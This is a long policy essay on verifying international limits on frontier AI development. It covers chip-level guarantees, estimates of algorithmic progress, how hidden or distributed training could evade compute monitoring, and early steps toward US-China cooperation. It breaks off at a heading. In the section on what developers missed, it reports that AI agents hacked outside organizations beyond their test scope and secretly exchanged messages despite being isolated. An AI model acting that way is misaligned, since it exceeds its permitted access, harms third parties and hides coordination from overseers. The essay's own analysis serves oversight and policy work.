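Governments could make some promises harder to break by building them into equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a protected processor to each AI chip. Depending on the type of agreement, the processor would either only provide evidence of what the chip had done or enforce rules by blocking forbidden work.

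Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment device could change a state's incentives when its survival is at stake. Hardware can still help, because a government that changes its mind has to defeat or replace the protections on thousands of chips, which takes time and may alert others. Rules in ordinary software offer much less protection, because the operator can replace them unless hardware or inspectors prevent it.

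Two rival blocs could each supply one of two processors for every chip, and the chip would lock if the processors gave different outputs. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the cost of the protections from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. The blocs could also make the tamper-resistant casings for each other's chips. Each would then want to build a casing that the other could not open.

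Inspectors would need to check the factories too. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of sampling at least one of them, and with 10,000 they would be almost certain to. But a thief may need to compromise only one device to copy a powerful model, and the chance of sampling that device is 0.1 percent. Built-in controls would therefore be much better at enforcing limits on large training runs than at preventing model theft.

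The limits in the chips would also have to change as technology improved. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several approvers to agree on each update, making updates expire after a time, and including baseline rules as a fallback. If every approver has to agree, no government can secretly rewrite the rules for its rivals' chips. But one government could block a stricter limit that the others thought was urgent.

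## Keeping verification in step with AI capability

A limit on training compute is an indirect way to limit what AI can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes limiting abilities directly as preferable, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a run that stays under a fixed limit can produce a more dangerous model each year.

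### How fast the compute requirement falls

The most common estimate of *algorithmic progress* is that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They started from a formula for how well a model predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants. Ho's team treated better methods as equivalent to having a larger model and more training text, and measured how fast this effective size grew.

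Other estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO. It also cites an estimate of about 3 times a year from Gundlach and colleagues, based on the falling price of using open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

A different method gave a central estimate of 6. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

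C = k log F + b

Here b measures the quality of the methods, and k measures how much capability increases with extra compute. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

The weak point is k, which Ho and colleagues could measure only in three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family shared one training recipe. They estimated a factor of 4 from one family and 20 from another, and statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50.

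MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, 16× to 60× a year, based on a line through the models of 2023–2025 that achieved the most for their training compute.

These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. The factor of 3 covers 2012–2023 and includes only *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns from a huge general collection of data. The factor of 16 to 60 covers newer models and includes *post-training*, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason step by step. It also describes catching up to a level others have already reached, which may be easier than reaching it first. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the tests, which would exaggerate the gain.

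The estimated contribution of better methods also depends on the performance target chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because early models could reach it with somewhat more compute. A hard target makes better methods appear to account for all the progress, because early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

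Six seems a safer planning figure than three, because a regime that overestimates the rate restricts some harmless work, while one that underestimates it may discover the mistake only after someone has trained a dangerous model.

### The same capability three years later

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. After three years, it is 10^26 / r^3. The table uses the same speed per H100 as the earlier examples.

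| Yearly fall in required compute | Compute needed after three years | Time with 1,000 H100s | Time with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 7.9 years | 495 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 107 days | 18 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 13 days | 2.3 years |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10^22 | 17 hours | 44 days |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 19 minutes | 20 hours |

Satellites reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100s or more. At a factor of 3, a site with about 1,000 could finish the run in less than four months, and at a factor of 6 it would need two weeks. The last two rows are less likely, because such a fast rate may not last for three years. If it did, someone with 16 H100s, the most the MIRI draft lets anyone keep undeclared, could train the dangerous model in six weeks or less.

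Hardware progress adds to the problem, though it is slower. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing capacity a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, or 2.2 over three years.

Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's *enforcement breaking point* as the level of compute at which the policy stops working. They find no such point for monitoring declared chips, although monitoring costs more as more people become able to break the rules. Controls on chip factories weaken as violations require less compute, because secret factories become more practical. But a secret factory would still be easier to find than the data center it supplied, so the search for hidden data centers stops working first. They cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, compared with at most 1,325 above 10 megawatts.

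A regime can reach this breaking point quickly. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need 290 days for the run today. After two years, it would need 32 days if that time fell by a factor of 3 each year, or eight days if it fell by a factor of 6. Inspectors who relied on whistleblowers or purchase records would have less time to find the site before the run finished.

A higher or lower starting limit changes the date but not the trend. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above a set level, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Algorithmic progress would make up that thousandfold difference in about six years at a factor of 3 a year, or in less than four at a factor of 6.

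Progress can also come in jumps. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That is almost two years of progress at the slower rate, and inspectors might get little warning of another such jump.

### Capability without one large training site

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question. Daley points out that such *reasoning models* can gain new abilities without a new training run. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

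A limit on inference would be harder to write than a limit on training, because a popular service that answers millions of easy questions may use far more compute than a laboratory working on one dangerous problem. Inspectors would have to look at what the model was doing, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Daley therefore defends training compute as a near-term warning sign and expects the parties to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

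*Distributed training* removes the need for a single large data center. Chips in a training run normally have to exchange data much faster than an ordinary internet connection allows, and two measures in the MIRI draft depend on this. The draft counts chips as one cluster if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, and it lets inspectors slow the connections at a declared site so that the chips can run existing models but not train new ones. Training methods that need less communication would weaken both measures.

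Algorithmic progress makes this kind of evasion more practical. To finish the run of 10^26 operations in 29 days today, a cheat would need 6,250 clusters of 16 H100s, even if splitting the work between them lost no efficiency. If algorithms became 6 times more efficient each year, after three years the cheat would need only 29 clusters to get the same result. This would still be a violation, because the draft treats chips that share a workload as one cluster, whatever the speed of their links. But inspectors would have to discover that 29 small, apparently unrelated groups of chips were working together, perhaps in several countries.

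### Restricting the research

One remedy is to restrict research, as the MIRI draft would, so that methods improve more slowly. A compute limit would not have this effect, because much of the research needs little compute.

Barnett (2025) studied 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. About half would have been possible under a limit of either eight H100s or about 10^21 operations, the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Nine used a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 operations in total, which a single H100 could perform in about 28 hours.

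Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers. Researchers may have used much more compute on failed attempts and on later tests with larger models. But they could also have used less if compute had been scarce.

Inspectors would therefore have to monitor research more directly. Scher lists 28 ways to do this and groups them by target. (The weaknesses in the table are a brief assessment, not part of Scher's list.)

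| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | A small project leaves few traces |
| Declared organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, advance registration of research plans | Staff can do banned work elsewhere |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training code and data, lists of approved models | No coverage of hidden chips |
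| The spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Preventing the creation or theft of models that can do AI research, protecting methods and data | A state may be able to steal them anyway |

Some of these mechanisms have good precedents. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Others are easy to carry out but weak. For example, companies could have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no banned research is under way, but Scher expects this to fail against a highly competent cheat. Governments could also use several of the mechanisms to spy on their critics or suppress legitimate science.

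Checks on training data are among the least developed, which is a serious gap. Epoch AI suggests that most of the progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms. An inspector who looked only for new algorithms could miss most of it.

The number of people to watch is manageable for now. The MIRI draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, though tens of millions of people have basic knowledge of the field. Scher guesses that a ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave.

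Even an imperfectly enforced ban could therefore delay progress considerably. Suppose research effort fell by 90 percent and progress slowed in proportion. A tenfold fall in the compute requirement would then take about 21 years instead of two if the requirement would otherwise fall by a factor of 3 a year, and about 13 years instead of 15 months if the factor were 6. Both assumptions are uncertain, and progress may slow less than effort does. A secret government project could hire the most productive researchers, who might account for a disproportionately large share of progress.

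### Proving ideas at scale

Researchers with eight chips may find a promising idea but be unable to tell whether it works at larger scale. Scher cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two leading engineers at Google, who say that many ideas that succeed in small experiments disappoint in larger ones. He also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depended on the scale of training. A secret project to advance the frontier would therefore need larger tests, which would make it easier to detect.

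Barnett found that the computing capacity used for innovations in published research was roughly doubling every year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. The code checks described earlier would make it hard to run tests of that size at a declared site.

This is a good reason to think research bans would be easier to verify than Barnett's main result suggests, but it may not stay true. A cheat only needs to show that an idea works at the scale where it plans to use it. If a dangerous run took 460 chips for a month, a test at a tenth of that scale would take 46. Also, no one outside the companies knows how much a shortage of compute limits frontier research. Scher notes that studies of automated AI research disagree about this.

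### When AI systems do the research

A secret AI project currently needs both chips and rare human experts. If AI systems learn to do most AI research, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. In June 2026 Scher wrote that people were still important to research at the leading companies, but that this would likely change substantially within several years.

Automation could shorten warning time by speeding up algorithmic progress. Scher and Thiergart note that developers can use a better training method in their very next run. If automation doubled the pace, a yearly factor of 3 would become a factor of 9. After one year of progress instead of two, the hidden site with 10,000 H100s could then finish the run in 32 days.

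There would also be fewer people to report the project. In the earlier whistleblower example, replacing 50 staff with five people and many copies of an AI model would cut the yearly chance of a report from 64 percent to 10 percent. Copies of a small model might even run on consumer hardware.

Inspectors could watch AI systems that do research far more closely than human researchers. At a declared site, they could record and automatically screen every instruction, program and result, and allow the chips to run only approved models. Human researchers can talk in private or work on an idea at home, and most would object strongly to constant surveillance. Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems this closely.

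Automation would therefore make declared sites easier to control and hidden sites more dangerous. The net effect could still be bad, because hidden sites are already the weakest part of the regime. A cheater would also need the weights of a model that can do AI research, but Scher doubts that company security could keep those weights from a well-resourced state. The MIRI draft aims to stop development before anyone has such a model, and this may be the strongest argument for an early agreement.

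### Rules for updating the limits

The parties could start with a timetable for lowering the limits. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, cutting the limit at the same rate keeps it at about that capability. But if the true factor is 6, the limit will be eight times too high after three years.

Even a correct timetable for lowering compute limits eventually makes them impractical. If the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s for an undeclared cluster were divided by 3 each year, it would fall to about 0.6 of an H100 after three years. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which the drafters doubt is possible and think would be wrong. Lower limits can therefore help for a while, but they cannot replace restrictions on research.

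Governments could also block the cuts. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days without the Executive Council's approval, which the United States or China could veto. A safer rule would let scheduled cuts take effect unless every council member agreed to cancel them, although a government that objected could still leave the treaty.

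Capability tests could show when the compute limits need to be lowered early. The MIRI draft provides for testing models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. If new models do better than older ones that used the same compute, methods must have improved despite the ban. The technical body could then lower the limits, and it could pause any training run that showed worrying abilities.

These tests would produce many false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress and found that their method usually detected it within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time when there was none. If progress accelerated in one review period out of ten and the method always detected it, only about 23 percent of alarms would be real. These alarms, too, should only start an investigation. A larger gap is that inspectors cannot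 test a model they don't know about.

In *red-team trials* like those Daley proposes, a friendly team would try to defeat the inspectors to test whether monitoring still worked. The team could build a concealed data center or split a forbidden training run among several companies. The parties would then have a measured limit for monitoring, which would be more reliable than the current 10-megawatt estimate for satellites.

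Trials on this scale are expensive, so the evidence will be limited. Inspectors would have to find 29 test sites out of 29 to be 95 percent confident of finding at least 90 percent of similar sites. The team may also be less inventive than a government with much more at stake, and cheats would learn what works from any published failures.

Finally, the parties need a rule for pausing AI work when monitoring falls behind. They could require a pause before the largest site that inspectors might miss can finish a dangerous run faster than the other parties can respond. If that site has 10,000 H100s and a response takes 60 days, the site would reach this point in about 17 months at a factor of 3, and in less than 11 months at a factor of 6.

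The MIRI draft has a similar rule for declared sites. If inspectors cannot be sure what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point.

Switching off declared chips leaves hidden ones running, so a government with a secret site would gain from everyone else's pause. Governments and companies would also lose so much money from a pause that they would press the technical body to certify weak monitoring as good enough. A country with few chips might obstruct inspections to force a shutdown that hurt its rivals more. The parties would have to limit any shutdown caused by obstruction to the country responsible, and agree in advance on what would end a general pause, such as inspectors finding a set share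 of concealed test sites.

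## First steps between companies and between governments

No government has yet accepted a limit on AI development that rivals could check. As of December 2026, the United States and China have a plan to warn each other of AI incidents, a series of talks, and a patchwork of rules and promises for AI companies. A mutual verification regime could grow from these in five steps: incident notices, shared tests of monitoring equipment, declarations of chips and data centers, trial inspections, and binding limits.

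The early steps do the least harm if the other side is dishonest, so the halt that Scher and colleagues propose in the MIRI draft belongs at the end of this sequence. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) prefers to begin with "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as modest and pragmatic.

### Incident notices

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only the superhuman systems that the MIRI draft would ban.

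The American announcement does not define an incident, as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The channel does not provide for verification, so a government that receives a notice has no right to check it, and a government that receives none cannot tell whether there was anything to report. A prompt notice could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for an attack by the United States unless the US government quickly told them what had happened.

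IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a fuller arrangement, with technical, industry and cybersecurity representatives and a joint review after each incident. The reviews would give officials from both countries practice at verification, because they would have to agree on what had happened.

Governments can share only what they know, and at present they may know little. Lee and Hedlin explain in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills on incident reporting have stalled in Congress. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

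China's government has more power over its companies but divides AI oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Lee and Hedlin add that many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or internal records.

### What developers missed in their own systems

The companies themselves may not know about an incident in time. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

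METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Other cases came to light that summer and autumn. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

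If OpenAI had been required to notify China of the Hugging Face attack, it could not have done so until a week after the attack ended, even if it had been completely honest. The network taps described earlier would have preserved evidence of traffic leaving a monitored data center, but someone would still have had to notice that something was wrong. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says more generally that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

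Each government can check the other's reporting against incidents it learns about independently. Suppose victims expose ten serious incidents in a year, nine of which the responsible country had promptly reported. That is a good sign, although the true reporting rate is probably below 90 percent, because incidents without an outside victim are easier to miss or hide. If the country had reported only three, the other side would have little reason to trust its declarations about chips. Even joint tests of equipment would be premature if officials used the notices mainly to embarrass each other or could not agree on the basic facts of an incident.

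### What else governments have agreed

The US-China dialogue has no inspectors either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help both countries measure dangerous abilities in the same way, but it would not show whether either had tested a particular model.

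Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made by AI, and not to let AI carry out major military actions autonomously (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention a military rule.

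*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It would be very hard to verify, because the evidence is inside military command systems that neither country would show the other, and because an officer who approves every target in two seconds is still technically involved in the decision.

Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain support a broader declaration led by France, as do companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Global News does not list the American or Chinese government among the supporters. The signatories promise early warnings of serious cyber and AI control incidents, and a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format. The declaration is non-binding and includes no verification. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a Canadian legal scholar, told Global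 News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The standard format could still help inspectors, who need comparable records.

### Outside checks on AI companies

Domestic checks on companies would give governments better information to share. The most intrusive proposal comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants AI companies to admit *embedded evaluators*. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that these outsiders would have the same access as employees while a company was developing a model, and would test whether the model had crossed agreed danger thresholds. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the idea in September and that OpenAI promised to match it.

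An embedded evaluator might have found the agents' message traffic in July before the attack, but only with access to the right logs and enough time to read them. It is just as important whom the evaluator may tell, because one who reports only to the company gives its rivals little new information.

China has no equivalent. Zhao says that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that the binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public and give outside evaluators no continuing role. The rules might therefore not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The Chinese government may also distrust Amodei's proposal, because his essay combines it with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China.

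In the United States, six companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Meeting these deadlines would show that the companies keep simple promises, but an auditor hired in December is unlikely to have examined much by the end of January.

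State laws go further in some respects. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, and it gives government bodies the power to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Under SB 53, companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger. Fifteen days is about half the length of the 29-day training run discussed earlier, so a report could arrive too late for an international alert.

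| Arrangement | Can rivals check one another? | Who learns the findings? | What penalty follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | No, unless rivals help choose them | Depends on each company's agreement | None in law |
| White House Accord | No | Company, auditor and board, with no duty to tell regulators | None announced |
| California's SB 53 | No, the state does the checking | The state, and the public in part | Up to $1 million per violation |
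| China's rules for AI services | No, Chinese regulators do the checking | Chinese regulators | Regulators can restrict public access |

SB 53's penalty of a million dollars, about the price of 32 H100s in 2025, is unlikely to deter a company that expects to gain billions from a violation. The law's reporting duties are probably more valuable for an international regime.

Lee and Hedlin want an industry body or government agency to choose and pay the auditors, which would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. But China would have no more reason to trust an auditor chosen by the American government than one chosen by OpenAI. Rival companies could start by hiring the same evaluator, or by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their public models in 2025. Those tests did not cover unreleased models or the training process, where most of the danger in a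 secret program would be.

### Testing monitoring equipment together

Rivals could test monitoring equipment on made-up workloads in a neutral laboratory, without giving each other access to a working data center. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider verification research suitable for cooperation because it carries less risk of spreading dangerous abilities or sensitive information than some other safety work (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

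The most relevant plan for such cooperation is the US-China paper that the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, published on 24 November 2026. In it, Shih and colleagues first turn broad goals into checkable claims. For example, inspectors can't check a promise that "AI will remain under human control", but they might be able to check that no training run at a certain site used more than 10^25 operations in March.

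The paper distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Of the tools described so far, auditors, embedded evaluators and visiting inspectors are oversight-based, zero-knowledge proofs are proof-based, and network taps, power sensors and features built into chips are infrastructure-based. Oversight could start soonest because it needs no new equipment.

Shih and colleagues caution that some of the methods are more mature than others, and Harack and colleagues expect data-center verification to need years of serious effort. There is interest in this work in both China and the United States. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong favors tamper-evident records of what AI systems do and tests that outsiders can repeat. The American think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare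 verification measures.

Joint tests would show whether the equipment produces the same result for both sides. If inspectors made 3,200 checks a month at each of 50 data centers, and one check in 10,000 produced a mismatch that nobody could explain, there would be 16 potential diplomatic disputes a month. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the two teams would need about 30,000 checks in a row without an unexplained mismatch. At one check a minute, that would take three weeks. Testing against deliberate cheating would take longer, because teams would need time to invent new tricks.

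The best precedent is the one Daley uses, the Group of Scientific Experts. The group began its 20 years of work on monitoring a nuclear test ban in 1976, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. A report to the Conference on Disarmament records contributions from American, Soviet and Chinese experts. In 1987 the group agreed to hold a large test of how countries could exchange and analyze seismic recordings, and it reported the results in 1992.

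A third test began full-scale operation in January 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty (Ringdal 1996). Under their mandate, the diplomats had to take the group's work into account (text published by the Acronym Institute). They could therefore design the treaty's monitoring system around methods that scientists from rival countries had already tried together.

AI negotiators cannot wait 20 years, because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number of chips a training run needs. Even at the slower rate discussed earlier, a run that needs 10,000 H100s today will need only about 40 in five years. Equipment designed to detect the larger cluster might not detect the smaller one. The two countries should therefore test in rounds of weeks or months, and install each useful device without waiting for the whole system to be ready.

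The test ban also shows that good monitoring does not guarantee a treaty. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground explosions to the standard governments had wanted in 1963, but countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after 1963. A comprehensive test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but had not entered into force 20 years later, when Rauf (2016) reported renewed calls for countries to ratify it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

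If the two teams cannot reproduce each other's results, or if each round of testing reveals another easy way to cheat, it is too early to rely on the equipment at real sites. The countries could still exchange basic declarations, which need little equipment, but they would first need to agree on how to compare records and protect the information in them.

### Declarations and trial inspections

The parties could begin by declaring their largest data centers, which are already visible in satellite images. This would reveal few secrets but add little confidence, since even a party that planned to cheat would declare a site that everyone knew about. A declaration is more informative when it includes details that the other side may be able to check in ways the owner doesn't know about, such as the number of chips at each site and their serial numbers.

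China's large stock of smuggled chips would make chip declarations awkward. If Chinese companies declared the serial numbers of those chips, American investigators could use them to trace the smugglers and cut off supplies. If the companies left the chips out, their declarations would be false. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for older chips that owners declared by a certain date.

The United States would also have to avoid using the declarations to tighten its export controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it issued rules restricting remote access to some advanced chips and servers, as Global Times reports. China objected to the rules. If either side used declarations to plan new trade restrictions or choose targets for sabotage, the other would have good reason to refuse inspections.

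A large unexplained gap should also delay more ambitious commitments. If a country declared 2 million H100-equivalents and its rival estimated 2.2 million, the estimate might be wrong, but the countries would need to resolve the difference before either relied on a cap.

Trial inspections could begin at one commercial data center in each country, preferably one that only runs finished models for customers. Inspectors would install taps, recompute samples and examine the building for a few months, with no limit in force and no penalties for what they found. The host could give a neutral party a sealed list of practice violations, then secretly run them. This kind of trial has a nuclear precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured an explosion at the other's test site, two years before the treaties limiting the size of such explosions entered into force.

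These trials would show whether inspectors can enter on time, find violations and leave without the host's secrets, and how long it takes to settle a disagreement. If two cooperative teams need 40 days to explain a mismatch, a binding cap on runs that take 29 days is premature. The cap would also be premature if inspectors miss many of the practice violations, or if the host keeps finding reasons to postpone visits. Success at a site chosen by a willing host would provide no evidence about undeclared sites, so the countries would also need the red-team trials described earlier.

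### Binding limits

A first binding rule could require only advance notice of large training runs, as Daley proposes, followed by a cap or halt if monitoring works. Giving notice would not slow anyone down, and the parties could practice with a rule whose failure would not be catastrophic.

Even this goes beyond what Trump has been willing to accept. After the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said he did not want to open American AI to China, because the United States was at least a year ahead. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

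By November Trump sounded slightly more flexible. He said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he opposed any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. A government that believes this would be very hard to deter from cheating.

China also has a reason to resist a cap, since one agreed now might preserve the American lead. Its government objects to measures that could stop it from catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to the American plan of 1946. The United States and China might find a cap easier to accept if it let China reach the American level before both stopped, but the United States would then have to give up its advantage.

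Incident notices and joint equipment tests are the only steps that clearly fit what both governments have said so far. They would not stop a dangerous project, but they would save time if an accident created political support for verification, as the discovery of Iraq's bomb program did for nuclear inspections.

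## Mutual verification and a single authority compared

Every step the United States and China have considered so far leaves AI development under national control. After a serious accident, governments might consider something more drastic, such as giving every large AI data center to one international body. Such a body would be harder to create than an inspection treaty, but it might be safer once it existed.

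### The case for a single authority

The main attraction of a single authority is that, if it did all the dangerous work, its engineers could stop for a year to study a problem without fearing that a competitor would overtake them.

But members would still compete over who ran the authority, where it put its data centers and who used its results first. A government could also seize the data centers in its territory. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that risk for atomic plants because a nation that seized them would need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war. A government that seized 100,000 H100s could finish the 10^26-operation run in 29 days. If the site already held a dangerous model, the government could use it immediately.

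A single authority might also decide faster. Aarne and Petrie point out that when every major power must approve a new rule, the power most willing to take risks sets the level of risk for everyone. A director who could tighten the limits overnight would avoid this problem. But governments would write the authority's constitution, and they would probably demand the same vetoes they would have under a treaty. Without them, they would have little protection against a decision that harmed them.

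The authority would also have less to inspect, because national programs would be illegal and nobody would have to work out whether a rival's data center was doing permitted work. The authority could also design its own sites to be easy to monitor, as the consultants wanted for uranium plants.

A single authority would still have to search for hidden projects. The authority proposed in 1946 would have surveyed the world continuously for uranium, with a permanent right to return to any region. An AI authority would need the same chip register, satellite images and informants as a mutual regime, and would have just as much trouble finding a site that draws less than 10 megawatts.

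Someone would also have to inspect the authority. The consultants suggested that a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, could oversee it much as committees of Congress oversee American agencies. But they wanted the authority to know more about atomic energy than anyone else, so that it would be the first to learn of new dangers. Overseers who know less than the staff cannot easily tell when the staff are hiding something. Governments would therefore need to keep their own experts and put their own taps in the authority's data centers. A single authority that governments could trust would need much of the equipment that engineers are designing for mutual verification.

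### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom has made a more general argument for strong global governance, which he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis, as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom does not claim to know whether the hypothesis is true.

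One of Bostrom's examples is a weapon that lets whoever strikes first win safely. Each government might attack for fear of being attacked, even if all of them would prefer that nobody had the weapon. A body that could impose a ban on every state would solve the problem. He doubts that ordinary bargaining would, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on only limited disarmament despite living with the threat of nuclear annihilation for decades. He also warns that governments may have too little time to build the necessary institutions once a new danger is obvious.

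In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Even if Bostrom is right, his argument supports reliable prevention rather than any particular institution. Bostrom wants the world to be able to settle the few disputes between states that could end in devastation, and a treaty that did this reliably would be enough.

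The hypothesis does describe a situation in which mutual verification would fail. If methods improved until someone could build a dangerous AI on a home computer, inspecting data centers would be useless, but so would having a single authority own them all. Preventing disaster might then require close surveillance of individuals everywhere, which would revive Bostrom's worry about a bad singleton.

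### The case for mutual verification

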